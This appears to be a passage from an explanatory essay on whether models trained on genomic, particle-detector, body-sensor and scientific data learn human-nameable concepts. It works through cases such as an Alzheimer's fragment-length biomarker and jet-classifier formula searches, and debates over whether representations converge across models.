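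The F1 score counts a feature's activity on an unrecorded gene as an error. In the earlier example, 180 of the feature's 900 active letters lay outside the regions marked as coding. Suppose those letters turn out to be a short gene, and biologists add it to the annotations, which then cover 1,180 letters. The feature's precision rises to 1, its recall to 0.76 and its F1 from 0.76 to 0.87, although the model has not changed.

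Selective reporting adds to the problem. In *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) used a language model to extract details from 3,575 papers that interpret machine-learning models in genomics, and checked 100 of the papers by hand. Of the papers, 86% used a single method of interpretation. Most reported only one to three successes, defined as agreement with established knowledge, and 2.81% tested an interpretation in a laboratory. If researchers publish only the features that match textbooks, readers will conclude that models represent what is in textbooks.

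Zhou and colleagues also show how to test an interpretation without relying on annotations. They took methods that rank the letters of a sequence by their importance to a model's prediction, replaced the top-ranked letters with a neutral symbol and measured how far the prediction fell. They did not test autoencoders, but researchers could similarly switch off a feature that matches no annotation and measure how much worse the model predicts DNA from species it was not trained on.

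### Fragment lengths in Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, the companies Goodfire and Prima Mente described a case very similar to the earlier blood-sample example. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools and tends to break between them. Many fragments are therefore about 167 letters long, made up of the 147 letters around one spool and a short connecting piece.

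Prima Mente trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA, including fragments from blood. The training data also recorded methylation, small chemical marks on the DNA that affect which genes are active. To detect Alzheimer's disease, the company added a classifier and trained it on blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* explains how the two companies then tried to find out what the classifier relied on.

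Probes could easily read both methylation and fragment length from the model's last layer, but they couldn't show which of them affected the diagnosis. So the researchers fitted a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each feature contributed to the result. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's.

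They then tried to do without the model. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. From these 2,478 candidates they kept the 11 that proved useful most consistently when they resampled the 81 people. They fitted a simple classifier to the 11 measures and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. They did the same with methylation and with estimates of which cell types the fragments came from. The results are given as an AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the retina studies, where 0.5 is guessing:

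| Simple classifier based on | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

These figures don't include a score for the full Pleiades model, which Goodfire describes only as comparable to leading protein-based tests. Without a number, it is hard to judge how much of the model's success fragment length explains.

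The intervals are wide because the test included only 25 people. If 12 of them had the disease and 13 did not, there would be 156 pairs of a patient and a healthy person, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean ranking about 122 of those pairs correctly. Moving one patient from the top of the list to the bottom would reverse 13 pairs and lower the AUROC by 0.08. The intervals for length and methylation also overlap, so the test does not firmly establish that length is the better signal.

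Fragment length might also reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. Goodfire acknowledges this and calls the work an early proof of concept. The test group came from a different study, which makes a quirk of one laboratory a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. The combined classifier performed at chance (0.51) on people with Parkinson's disease, so it probably doesn't detect nervous system damage in general. The company that built the model and the company that interpreted it reported the result, and both benefit if the method looks successful. Independent researchers would need to repeat the result in a much larger group before anyone could rely on it.

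If the result holds up, the distinction was unnamed only in a limited sense. Researchers already used the lengths of DNA fragments to look for cancer, but according to Goodfire nobody had systematically applied them to Alzheimer's. The classifier connected fragment length with Alzheimer's, both of which people already had concepts of, much as the retina networks connected blood vessels with sex.

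The distinction was also easy to state. In the blood of people with Alzheimer's, an unusual share of the DNA fragments from certain regions of the genome seem to be too short to wrap around one spool. A specialist can start designing experiments from that description, although diagnosing someone requires the classifier's 11 measurements and a weight for each.

It was easy partly because people already knew how to measure fragment length. The researchers recognised what the nine features had in common because length was among the properties they checked, and they could then build a classifier from standard measures of it. If the features had correlated with nothing that anyone measures, the search would have left nine unexplained features and no candidates to test.

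## What models of particle detectors and body sensors represent

Particle physicists used a network's decisions to search through thousands of formulas, most of which nobody had applied to the problem before. This was more ambitious than the Alzheimer's researchers' approach of checking a model's features against a few known measurements.

### From a collision to a jet

At the Large Hadron Collider, bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second. Tracking layers record where charged particles pass, and blocks of material called calorimeters measure how much energy particles deposit in each cell. A fast selection system, the trigger, keeps at most a few thousand crossings a second and permanently discards the rest. Physicists wrote its rules, such as a minimum momentum for a muon, so human ideas about what is interesting shape the data before any model receives them. Networks now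 help with the selection too. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) note in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* that physicists often distil large networks into small, fast ones for the trigger.

A quark or gluon produced in a collision turns into a spray of other particles, called a jet, before it can reach the detector. Software then groups the energy deposits in the detector into jets. A heavy particle called the W boson often decays into two quarks. If the W is moving fast enough, their jets merge into one wide jet with two dense clusters of energy, whereas a jet from a single quark or gluon usually has only one cluster.

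In *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2020) studied a network that had learned to tell these two kinds of jet apart. Its input was a 32-by-32-pixel image of each simulated jet, with brightness representing momentum at right angles to the beam. Physicists already had six standard quantities for the task, including the jet's mass and several measures of how its energy clusters. A small network that combined the six reached an AUC of 0.9504, and the image network reached 0.9531. The gap was tiny but about nine times its statistical uncertainty, so the images contained useful information that the six quantities did not capture.

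### Comparing how two classifiers order jets

Two classifiers can have the same AUC and still group jets differently. Suppose A and B are W jets, C and D are ordinary jets, and a higher score means "more like a W":

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Formula F | 50 | 40 | 45 | 10 |
| Formula G | 30 | 45 | 40 | 10 |

The jets form four pairs of one W jet and one ordinary jet. Each of the three classifiers ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so each has an AUC of 0.75. F makes the same mistake as the network, ranking C above B, so it agrees with the network on all four pairs. G ranks B and C correctly but puts C above A, so it agrees with the network on only two.

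Faucett and colleagues call this share of agreements the average decision ordering. Two classifiers $f$ and $g$ agree on a W jet $x$ and an ordinary jet $x'$ if

$$(f(x)-f(x'))\,(g(x)-g(x')) > 0$$

A value of 1 means they order every pair the same way, and 0.5 means they have no consistent relation. The measure doesn't depend on the size of the scores, so it can compare a network's output with a formula in different units.

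### The seventh quantity

The formulas came from a family called energy flow polynomials, which other physicists had already defined. One of the simplest is

$$\sum_{a}\sum_{b} z_a z_b\,\theta_{ab}$$

where $z_a$ is the share of the jet's momentum in cell $a$ and $\theta_{ab}$ is the angle between cells $a$ and $b$. If all the momentum is in one cell, the result is 0. If two cells 0.4 apart have half each, the result is $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. Other members of the family combine more cells at a time, or raise the momenta and angles to different powers. The search covered 7,545 of them.

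The researchers first collected pairs of jets that the image network and the six standard quantities ordered differently. They then looked for the formula that agreed with the network most often on those pairs. The winner was

$$\sum_{a,b,c,d} (z_a z_b z_c z_d)^2\,(\theta_{bc}\,\theta_{ab}\,\theta_{ac}\,\theta_{ad})^{1/2}$$

This is zero for any jet with energy in only one or two cells, because at least two of $a$, $b$ and $c$ must then be the same cell, and the angle between a cell and itself is zero. The formula therefore measures how far a jet departs from two clean clusters, and squaring the momenta gives the most energetic particles extra weight. Adding this seventh quantity raised the AUC to 0.9528, which matches the network within the uncertainty. The search thus named a previously unnamed distinction, using a type of formula that physicists had overlooked for W jets.

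It is less clear that the network makes this distinction. The six quantities matched the network on 97.1% of all pairs, and adding the seventh didn't change that figure. Even separately trained copies of the network would probably disagree on some pairs, so the remaining 3% may mean little. But other formulas did almost as well. A plain count of the jet's constituents came third in the search and raised the AUC to 0.9525. Faucett and colleagues suggest that one formula describes W jets better and the other describes ordinary jets better, which happens to have a similar effect. When they started again from only the jet's mass and momentum, the search reached an AUC of 0.9528 with a different set of seven formulas.

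Using the network to guide the search was still helpful. A search guided by the correct labels instead never got above 0.951, because it kept focusing on pairs that no classifier could order correctly.

### Electrons, muons and a gap that stayed open

Later studies applied the method to other particles. *Learning to Identify Electrons* (Collado, Howard and colleagues, 2020) found that seven standard quantities plus a single formula could distinguish electrons from jets almost as well as a network could. One formula that worked was the sum of the squared momentum shares, $\sum_a z_a^2$. Physicists already used it to tell quark jets from gluon jets, so the study found a new use for a known quantity.

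Muons often come from the decay of a W or similar particle, but they can also come from inside a jet. The standard way to distinguish the two sources is to add up the energy in a cone around the muon. In *Learning to Isolate Muons*, Collado, Bauer and colleagues (2021) combined ten cones of different sizes and found that adding five formulas raised the AUC to that of the best network. However, the combination agreed with the best network on only 90% of pairs, while a second network with a lower AUC of 0.841 agreed with the best network on 95%. Matching a network's accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether a set of formulas groups things as the network does.

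These studies used simulated collisions, in which the correct label is known. A simulation contains only the physics that people programmed into it, including any errors, so a network trained on it can't discover a new force. *Learning to Isolate Muons in Data* (Witkowski, Nachman and Whiteson, 2023) used real collisions that the CMS experiment recorded in 2012. Nobody could label individual muons, so the researchers trained the network to distinguish two mixtures, one with 98.9% of its muons from heavy particles and the other with 56.0%. One formula again closed most of the gap. The earlier study had not found this formula in simulation, and the formulas it had found did slightly worse on the real data. Some of what a network learns from simulated jets may therefore reflect the simulator rather than real collisions.

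The method was least successful in *Learning to Identify Semi-Visible Jets* (Faucett, Hsu and Whiteson, 2022). Some theories predict such jets, in which part of the energy goes into dark matter that leaves no trace in the detector. In the simulated case with the widest gap between the network and 15 standard quantities, the network reached an AUC of 0.776 and the quantities 0.736. Adding one formula to the quantities raised their AUC only to 0.747. Much of the missing information seemed to come from particles with very little momentum, which simulations model poorly. But a gap of 0.021 remained when the researchers removed the faintest parts of each jet, and adding 200 formulas reduced it to 0.010.

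| Task | Standard quantities | Formulas added | With formulas | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W jets | 0.9504 | 1 | 0.9528 | 0.9531 |
| Electrons | 0.945 | 1 | 0.970 | 0.972 |
| Muons, simulated | 0.807 | 5 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| Muons, real collisions | 0.848 | 1 | 0.871 | 0.874 |
| Semi-visible jets, faint parts removed | 0.717 | 200 | about 0.728 | 0.738 |

### What a successful translation shows

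Physicists usually prefer formulas whose value stays the same when a particle splits into two that travel in the same direction, or gives off another with almost no energy, because they can calculate such formulas from theory. The winning formula in the W-jet search lacks this property because it squares each particle's share of the momentum. If a particle with 40% of the momentum splits into two with 20% each, the sum of the shares stays the same, but the sum of their squares falls from 0.16 to 0.08. Had the researchers searched only formulas with this property, the best addition would have reached 0.9507 and barely narrowed the gap.

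Faucett and colleagues stress that they found the new formulas only because their search space was large enough. With a smaller one, the search would have failed on the same network and the same jets, and someone who saw only that failure might have concluded that the network used a distinction people could not express. A successful search is therefore evidence against distinctions people cannot grasp only where people have already written down a family of formulas that contains a good match.

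A failed search is weak evidence here too, because the right formula may lie outside the family. The search also adds one formula at a time, so it can miss two that are useful only together. Four of the six standard quantities for W jets are ratios of formulas from this family, and the researchers warn that their method might not find such ratios by itself. Choosing a family depends on what physicists already understand about jets, and the researchers know of no way to automate it.

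Of the cases here, the semi-visible jets come closest to a distinction that can't be translated into human terms. In principle, some combination of energy flow polynomials can express any property of a jet, so the practical question is how long the combination has to be. These jets had an average of 60 constituents after the faint parts were removed. Two hundred formulas closed only half of the gap, and that many formulas are hardly a summary of 60 particles. Faucett and colleagues conclude that the space they explored doesn't appear to contain a compact description, but they suggest that theorists might construct a better quantity for the purpose.

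Gambhir and colleagues call a model interpretable if people can understand or approximate how it reaches its output, and explainable if they can also connect it to existing knowledge of the subject. Researchers could therefore work out every step of a calculation inside a network and still be unable to explain it, because nothing in physics yet corresponds to it. Gambhir and colleagues also conjecture that any model with predictive value has something about it that people can explain or partly interpret. This is weaker than explanatory optimism, since "something" could be a small part of what the model does.

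### Looking inside a jet classifier

The formula searches compared outputs, whereas *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) examined the internal activity of a small network that identifies jets from top quarks. The network has 16 attention heads, components that each combine information from different particles in the jet. Six of them alone recovered 97.3% of the full network's AUC, but this is less impressive because about one in 25 randomly chosen sets of six did at least as well.

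A top quark decays into a W boson and a bottom quark, and the W then decays into two more quarks. The resulting jet should therefore have three clusters, and the textbook quantities for finding top quarks measure three-cluster structure. Rai and Ganguly fitted probes for several such quantities and found two-cluster structure easier to read from the network's activity than three-cluster structure. They suggest that the network has simplified its task to finding the W inside the jet.

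If they are right, the network outputs the label "top quark" while mainly representing the pair of clusters from a W boson. Top quarks and these pairs usually occur together in the training data, so the label alone could not show which one the network represents. Researchers could test this by giving the network jets from W bosons that did not come from top quarks. If it labelled them top quarks with high confidence, its grouping would be closer to "contains a W". Either way, the probes could find only structures that physicists had already named.

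Unlike that network, foundation models for detectors learn without labels, for example by predicting missing particles or hits. In 2025, Park and colleagues trained one on more than 11 million collision events. They found that its internal activity was not organised around any single task, but that one linear transformation could adapt it to each task they tried. This suggests that the model keeps a broad description of the event instead of sorting events into physicists' categories. Physicists had defined those tasks, however, so the result gives little evidence about what else the description contains.

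### Pulse, movement and sleep

Body sensors raise the same problem of labels. A smartwatch measures movement with an accelerometer and the pulse by shining light into the skin and recording how much comes back. People can feel their own pulse, but not the exact shape of each wave of blood. A sleep laboratory records brain waves, eye movements, muscle activity, heartbeat and breathing through the night.

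Models learn from these recordings in much the same ways as from satellite images. Google researchers hid parts of smartwatch recordings from more than 165,000 people and trained a model to fill them in. Apple researchers used contrastive learning, which treats two stretches of pulse data from the same person as a matching pair. This rewards the model for representing whatever stays constant in one person but differs between people, and for ignoring temporary changes, such as those from climbing stairs. Age and sex fit that description well, so it makes sense that simple probes can predict both from the model's embeddings, even though neither label was supplied during this stage of training.

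A model can predict a label without representing what the label names. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), one feature from a language model picked out headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.782. According to an automatically generated description, the feature responded to strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation. The same study shows that such descriptions are sometimes wrong, but a feature for numbers could predict a headline's date if headlines from different periods used numbers differently.

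Age can produce the same effect in medical predictions. If 1% of 1,000 people aged 50 and 15% of 1,000 people aged 80 later develop a disease, a feature that records only a person's age group would predict the disease with an AUC of about 0.74. It would not help predict which of two people of the same age is more likely to develop it.

Thapa and colleagues described a model called SleepFM in January 2026. They trained it on about 585,000 hours of sleep recordings from about 65,000 people to match each type of signal with the others recorded at the same time. From one night's sleep, it could then help predict 130 later conditions with a concordance index of at least 0.75. This index is similar to the AUC but takes into account when people fall ill. The model scored 0.85 for dementia and 0.84 for death from any cause. Both become much more common with age, so a large part of these scores could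 come from age alone. The model did better than a comparison based on age, sex and other basic facts, which is good evidence that the recordings add useful information. But this doesn't show that the model has a feature for the early stages of dementia. It might instead represent broken sleep, irregular breathing or a weak heart, which doctors already have names for.

Apple's research on age is more revealing because it examines the model's errors. In 2025, Miller and colleagues used pulse recordings from a study of 213,593 people to estimate each person's age. People whose estimated age was higher than their real age had higher rates of heart disease, heart failure and diabetes. The estimates also rose sharply during pregnancy. If the model represented only years since birth, its errors should not have followed this pattern. It seems instead to represent some condition of the body that usually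 changes with age, which researchers found by using age as a label.

The condition may be arterial stiffness, which doctors can already measure directly. Arteries stiffen as people get older, and this changes the shape of the pulse wave. Researchers could test this explanation with the method Faucett and colleagues used, searching a family of formulas for the wave's shape to find any that order people as the model does. If known measures of stiffness didn't fully explain the model's ordering, researchers would have to decide, as with the semi-visible jets, whether the problem was the model's grouping or their own list of formulas.

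## Whether models fed by different instruments come to represent the same things

Physicists could compare a network's ordering of jets only with formulas they already had. Researchers can compare two models with each other without such formulas. If a model trained on infrared spectra and a model trained on photographs grouped the same materials together, the instrument would matter less than the argument from different senses implies. Unfamiliar groupings might then come from small or poorly trained models, and might fade as the models improved.

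### The Platonic hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. In this analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and the shared representation would describe the reality that produces them.

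"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect models to converge. A network that does many tasks must satisfy many constraints at once, and fewer representations satisfy all of them than satisfy one or two. A bigger network can compute more functions, so it is more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to favor the simpler of the solutions that fit the data, which leaves large networks less room to differ.

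These reasons to expect convergence are much stronger for general-purpose models than for specialised ones. Huh and colleagues accept that a system that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may share very little. Accuracy alone doesn't guarantee convergence. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) analyses a simplified linear network that can converge perfectly, but notes that most of its lowest-error solutions lack the shared representation. Convergence therefore requires training to favour the shared solution over others that are just as accurate.

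The evidence in the original paper comes mainly from images and text. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more of 19 visual tasks had more similar representations. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. Better language models aligned more closely with the vision models, but alignment reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

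### A world in which convergence follows

Huh and colleagues also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world. It consists of separate events, and each sensor gives every event its own reading, so the reading always identifies the event. The learner uses contrastive training, as some satellite models do, to tell pairs of readings that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. It does this best if the similarity between its embeddings of readings $a$ and $b$ equals, up to a constant,

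$$K(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

This quantity, the pointwise mutual information, is positive if $a$ and $b$ occur together more often than chance and negative if less often. If a camera and a microphone each gave every event its own reading, any two events would occur together equally often in both recordings. $K$ would therefore be the same for both, and the two learners would learn the same similarities between events even though pixels don't resemble sounds.

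The assumption fails whenever a sensor gives the same reading for two different events, as the eye does with metamers. Suppose we pick pairs of neighbouring points in a landscape. The first point is leaf in 10% of pairs and green paint in another 10%, and the second is soil in 20%. Leaf and soil occur together in 6% of pairs, compared with the 2% expected by chance, so $K = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Paint and soil occur together in only 1% of pairs, so $K = \ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. A learner with an infrared band will therefore place leaf near soil and paint far from it.

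A colour camera records both surfaces as green. Green appears with soil in 7% of pairs, compared with 4% expected by chance, so the camera's learner gets a single similarity of $\ln 1.75 \approx 0.56$ instead of one for each surface. More data would make that estimate more precise but would not separate the two surfaces.

Huh and colleagues themselves suggest that when sensors lose information, the alignment between two models may rise only to a level set by the information their inputs share and by each model's capacity. For a microscope and a sequencing machine used on Anna's and Maria's liver and nerve cells, that level is zero, so two perfect models of the same four cells could have nothing in common.

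Co-occurrence still matters because it means that similarities need not come from the receptors alone. In one test, Huh and colleagues treated pixel colours as arbitrary symbols that did not reveal which colours were similar. They computed $K$ from how often two colours appeared within four pixels of each other in small photographs. The resulting map of colours resembled both human judgements of similarity and a map derived from language models. But the photographs recorded only red, green and blue, so all three started from distinctions that people can see.

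### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell reach a similar conclusion by a different route in *Natural Latents* (2025). They consider two agents who make the same predictions about the same observations but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. They ask when one agent's latent must be a function of the other's, so that translation between the two is possible.

Suppose Alice and Bob both watch 20,000 flips of a biased coin. Alice explains the flips by the coin's bias, $\Lambda$, which she could work out from the first 10,000 flips ($X_1$) or from the last 10,000 ($X_2$):

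$$\Lambda = f(X_1) = g(X_2)$$

Bob uses some other latent, $M$. We know only that, given $M$, the first half of the flips reveals nothing more about the second half, so $f(X_1)$ and $g(X_2)$ are independent given $M$. But they are also equal, and independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. $M$ therefore determines $\Lambda$, and Alice's concept of bias can be calculated from Bob's model, however strange that model is. With a finite number of flips this is only approximately true, and the theorem allows for small errors.

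Alice's latent is natural if either half is enough to recover it and it accounts for everything the halves have in common. Many properties leave traces in several places, so the result gives good reason to expect that even agents with very different internal workings will share some concepts.

However, the theorem requires the agents to share their observables and agree on the probabilities. If Alice's data include an infrared band and Bob's do not, the theorem gives no guarantee about latents that Alice needs only for that band. It supports translation where two instruments overlap, but the groupings most likely to be foreign are outside that overlap.

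### Neighbours and distances

To test any of this on real models, researchers need a score for representational alignment, the degree to which two systems treat the same items as similar to one another. Huh and colleagues mostly used mutual nearest neighbours. For each item $i$, they listed its $k$ nearest neighbours in one model, $S_i$, and in the other, $T_i$, and counted how many appeared in both lists. The score for $n$ items is the average overlap:

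$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{|S_i \cap T_i|}{k}$$

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole layout. Let $K_{ij}$ be the similarity of items $i$ and $j$ in one model and $L_{ij}$ their similarity in the other, both calculated after subtracting the average embedding. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2\,\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

Both scores have a maximum of 1, but they can differ greatly. Suppose two models each represent six materials with a single number:

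| | Leaf | Moss | Brick | Tile | Snow | Ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

In both models, leaf's nearest neighbour is moss, brick's is tile and snow's is ice, so the neighbour score with $k = 1$ is a perfect 1. CKA is only 0.25, because model A puts the building materials between the plants and the frozen water, while model B puts the plants in the middle. The models therefore agree on which things belong together but not on how the groups relate.

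### Alignment by accident

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can score higher on such measures without being more alike. Unrelated embeddings partly align by chance when they have many dimensions and the test includes few items. This affects CKA far more than neighbour overlap, whose chance level is $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours among $n$ items, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

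The problem is worse for deeper models, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing, so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and repeated the whole comparison many times. They took a threshold $\tau$ that about 95% of the shuffled scores stayed below, and rescaled the real score $s$:

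$$s_{cal} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large pair scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.32. The corrected scores are 0.125 and 0.118, so the apparent rise disappears.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the original study. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the global trend largely disappears, which is fair, though some of it remains. They also found that the models' representations matched in which items were neighbours but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

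They therefore propose that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods but not on a shared overall geometry, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. Shared neighbourhoods would be enough for models to have many groupings in common. In the example with six materials, both models form the pairs that we would call plants, building materials and frozen water.

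### What happens in a bigger gallery

Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that with only 1,024 pictures, two models can match a picture to the same neighbour because the set contains nothing closer. If the collection contains only two cars, each is the other's nearest neighbour in both models. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

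They compared one vision model with one language model on collections of different sizes:

| Neighbours counted | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

The measure still worked in the large collections, where pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between vision and language models stayed stable when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of items at each collection size. But 1% of 15 million is 150,000 pictures, a group about as specific as "vehicles". Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also roughly 1%, so the Aristotelian result may concern the same broad categories.

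It is also unclear whether the trend continues. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, and found that alignment with vision levelled off as scores on reasoning tests rose, but the old trend partly continued on two tests of everyday language prediction.

Koepke and colleagues tested whether the captions left out too much by using captions of up to 500 words and comparing how the models ranked all the distances between pictures. Agreement between language and vision models improved until the captions were 100 to 250 words long, then levelled off at 51% to 58% of the agreement among different vision models. The researchers conclude that the models organise the same content differently, and they use Uexküll's term to describe the result as overlapping umwelten.

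This is good evidence against full convergence at present, but the reason is less certain. Even 500 words omit most of what a photograph contains, so missing information may still explain some of the gap. The division between shared broad categories and separate fine detail is also not clear-cut. For distances within a single category, agreement was 77% to 85% of the level between vision models, higher than for all distances together.

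### Fifty-nine models of matter

Photographs and captions both come from people, so they are a poor test of whether models fed by instruments unlike human senses come to represent the same things. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models that process molecules, materials and proteins. Some receive a molecule as a string of characters ("CCO" for ethanol), while others receive the positions of its atoms in space. The study also included models of protein sequences, models of protein structures and ordinary language models.

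Models with different inputs had clearly aligned representations. For small molecules, the best-matched pairs of string-based and atom-position models aligned more strongly than the highest values reported for vision and language models. Protein sequence and structure models aligned nearly twice as strongly as the best small-molecule pairs. Among models of materials, those that predicted energies more accurately had representations more similar to those of the most accurate model.

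The small molecules nearly meet the derivation's idealised assumption that every reading identifies the event. Edamadaka and colleagues explain that these molecules were near their lowest-energy shapes, so the string determines most of the information in the atom positions. The result therefore fits the derivation well, but it doesn't show that models form the same representation when their instruments lose different information.

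Shared training data also explain part of the agreement. On familiar kinds of material, two models trained on the same data but with different designs were more alike than two models with the same design trained on different data. The materials models also learned from energies that people calculated with approximate quantum-mechanical methods, so some of what the models share may come from those calculations.

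One model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules accurately, but its representations were not much like those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues think the model is stuck in a solution that works only for a narrow range of chemistry, and a competing model beat it on a broader test. But its accuracy on small molecules shows that a representation can be good for one purpose without resembling the common one.

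On molecules unlike those in most of the models' training data, nearly all the models performed poorly yet carried almost identical information. This is the most important result for judging alignment, because it shows that models can agree without representing the molecules accurately. Their representations had lost details needed to describe large, complex structures, and the models clustered by design instead of by training data. Global measures of alignment were even higher on these molecules than on familiar materials, although agreement on neighbours was lower.

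A high score therefore supports the Platonic hypothesis only if the models also perform well on the test items. Edamadaka and colleagues accept that models do not yet encode a universal structure of matter.

### Galaxies in images and spectra

*The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) compares alignment between models with an independent standard from astronomy. It uses 45,000 galaxies for which astronomers had already estimated the redshift (how far a galaxy's light has shifted to longer wavelengths, which indicates distance), the mass of the stars, and the rate of star formation relative to that mass. The researchers fitted probes for these three quantities to models from eleven families, then tested whether models were more alike when the quantities were easier to read from them.

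Agreement on neighbours rose with probe accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.68 to 0.72 for models of adjacent sizes in the same family, depending on the telescope survey. CKA showed no significant trend. Both measures were corrected for chance as Gröger and colleagues recommend, so the pattern supports the Aristotelian hypothesis over the Platonic one.

In another test, the researchers removed the directions that encoded the three quantities from 21 pairs of models. Alignment fell in every pair, but not when they removed random directions. This is good evidence that the shared part contains physics that astronomers have named, though it doesn't show what the rest contains.

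Most of these models had learned from ordinary images or from images and text, and only one had learned from large numbers of galaxy images. The researchers also turned each telescope's data into pictures with three colour channels, even when the original light was infrared. The study therefore mostly shows how networks trained on human-centred data respond to telescope data, rather than what a network learns from a telescope. The model trained on galaxies followed the same trends as the others, but it also received the data as three-channel pictures.

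Comparing images with spectra is closer to the question. A spectrum records how much light of each wavelength comes from a galaxy and contains no picture of its shape. Borrell and colleagues gave the spectra of 18,600 galaxies to the model Specformer and images of the same galaxies to the vision models. The better the probes worked on a vision model, the more its neighbours overlapped with Specformer's. Matching ten neighbours out of 18,600 is also a much finer test than matching ten out of 1,024. However, the trend was far less steep than the one between images from two telescopes.

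How surprising this is depends on how Specformer was trained. Borrell and colleagues write that it had never been shown an image, but their list of models gives its training as "contrastive". Specformer comes from an earlier project, AstroCLIP, which first trained an encoder to fill in missing parts of spectra, then used contrastive training to match spectra with images of the same galaxies. Their text fits the encoder before the contrastive training, but their list fits it afterwards.

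If the study used the first-stage version of Specformer, training on images and training on spectra independently produced partly similar neighbourhoods. If it used the later version, the alignment is much weaker evidence of convergence, because training had already rewarded Specformer for representing whatever images also show.

Borrell and colleagues also excluded one family, DINOv3, from most of the later tests after finding that alignment usually fell as its models grew. Its smaller models had been trained to imitate one large model, and as their size increased, they generally became more like that model and less like the other families. Excluding DINOv3 makes the remaining trend look more general than it is. The family's results also show that the training target can pull good models away from the common representation.

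### Overlapping constraints

Such exceptions are unsurprising under the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis. Bosch and colleagues propose that a system's representations depend on the constraints under which it develops, including its sensors, data, objectives and resources. On this view, systems align where their constraints overlap and diverge elsewhere, and each may be well suited to its own circumstances.

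They argue that many differences between systems' representations are systematic. For example, many vision networks rely on texture to recognise objects where people rely on shape, and the way an animal's visual system trades sharpness for speed depends on how it hunts or escapes. They oppose the view, which they call Universality, that good systems approach a single best representation and that differences are leftover errors. They argue that giving a bee more brain capacity and more data would not give it human representations.

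This is partly unfair to Huh and colleagues, who accept that models with different information cannot fully converge. The disagreement is about what happens to the remaining differences as models become larger and more general. Bosch and colleagues expect many to persist, because objectives and resources still differ. They allow that a huge model might contain many umwelten at once, but expect only parts of it to resemble any one animal.

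They attribute the alignment found so far to the human-centred umwelt that most tested models share. If they are right, the studies have sampled only one cluster. *An Ontology of Representations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that models converge on the statistics of the world at a human scale.

The Umwelt hypothesis can explain almost any result after the fact, because researchers can infer how much two models' constraints overlapped from how closely the models align. To test the hypothesis, they would have to estimate the overlap before measuring the alignment. The matter study comes closest to this, since it separated the effects of training data from those of design, but only for models whose inputs and tasks people had chosen in similar ways.

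Imagine two models of the same hillsides, one trained only on infrared spectra and the other only on radar echoes, with no human labels. None of the papers describes this experiment, but their hypotheses imply different outcomes:

| Change to the models | Platonic | Aristotelian | Umwelt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both become larger and learn more tasks | Similarities converge as far as the shared information allows | Neighbours converge, but distances may not | Convergence stops where the remaining constraints differ |
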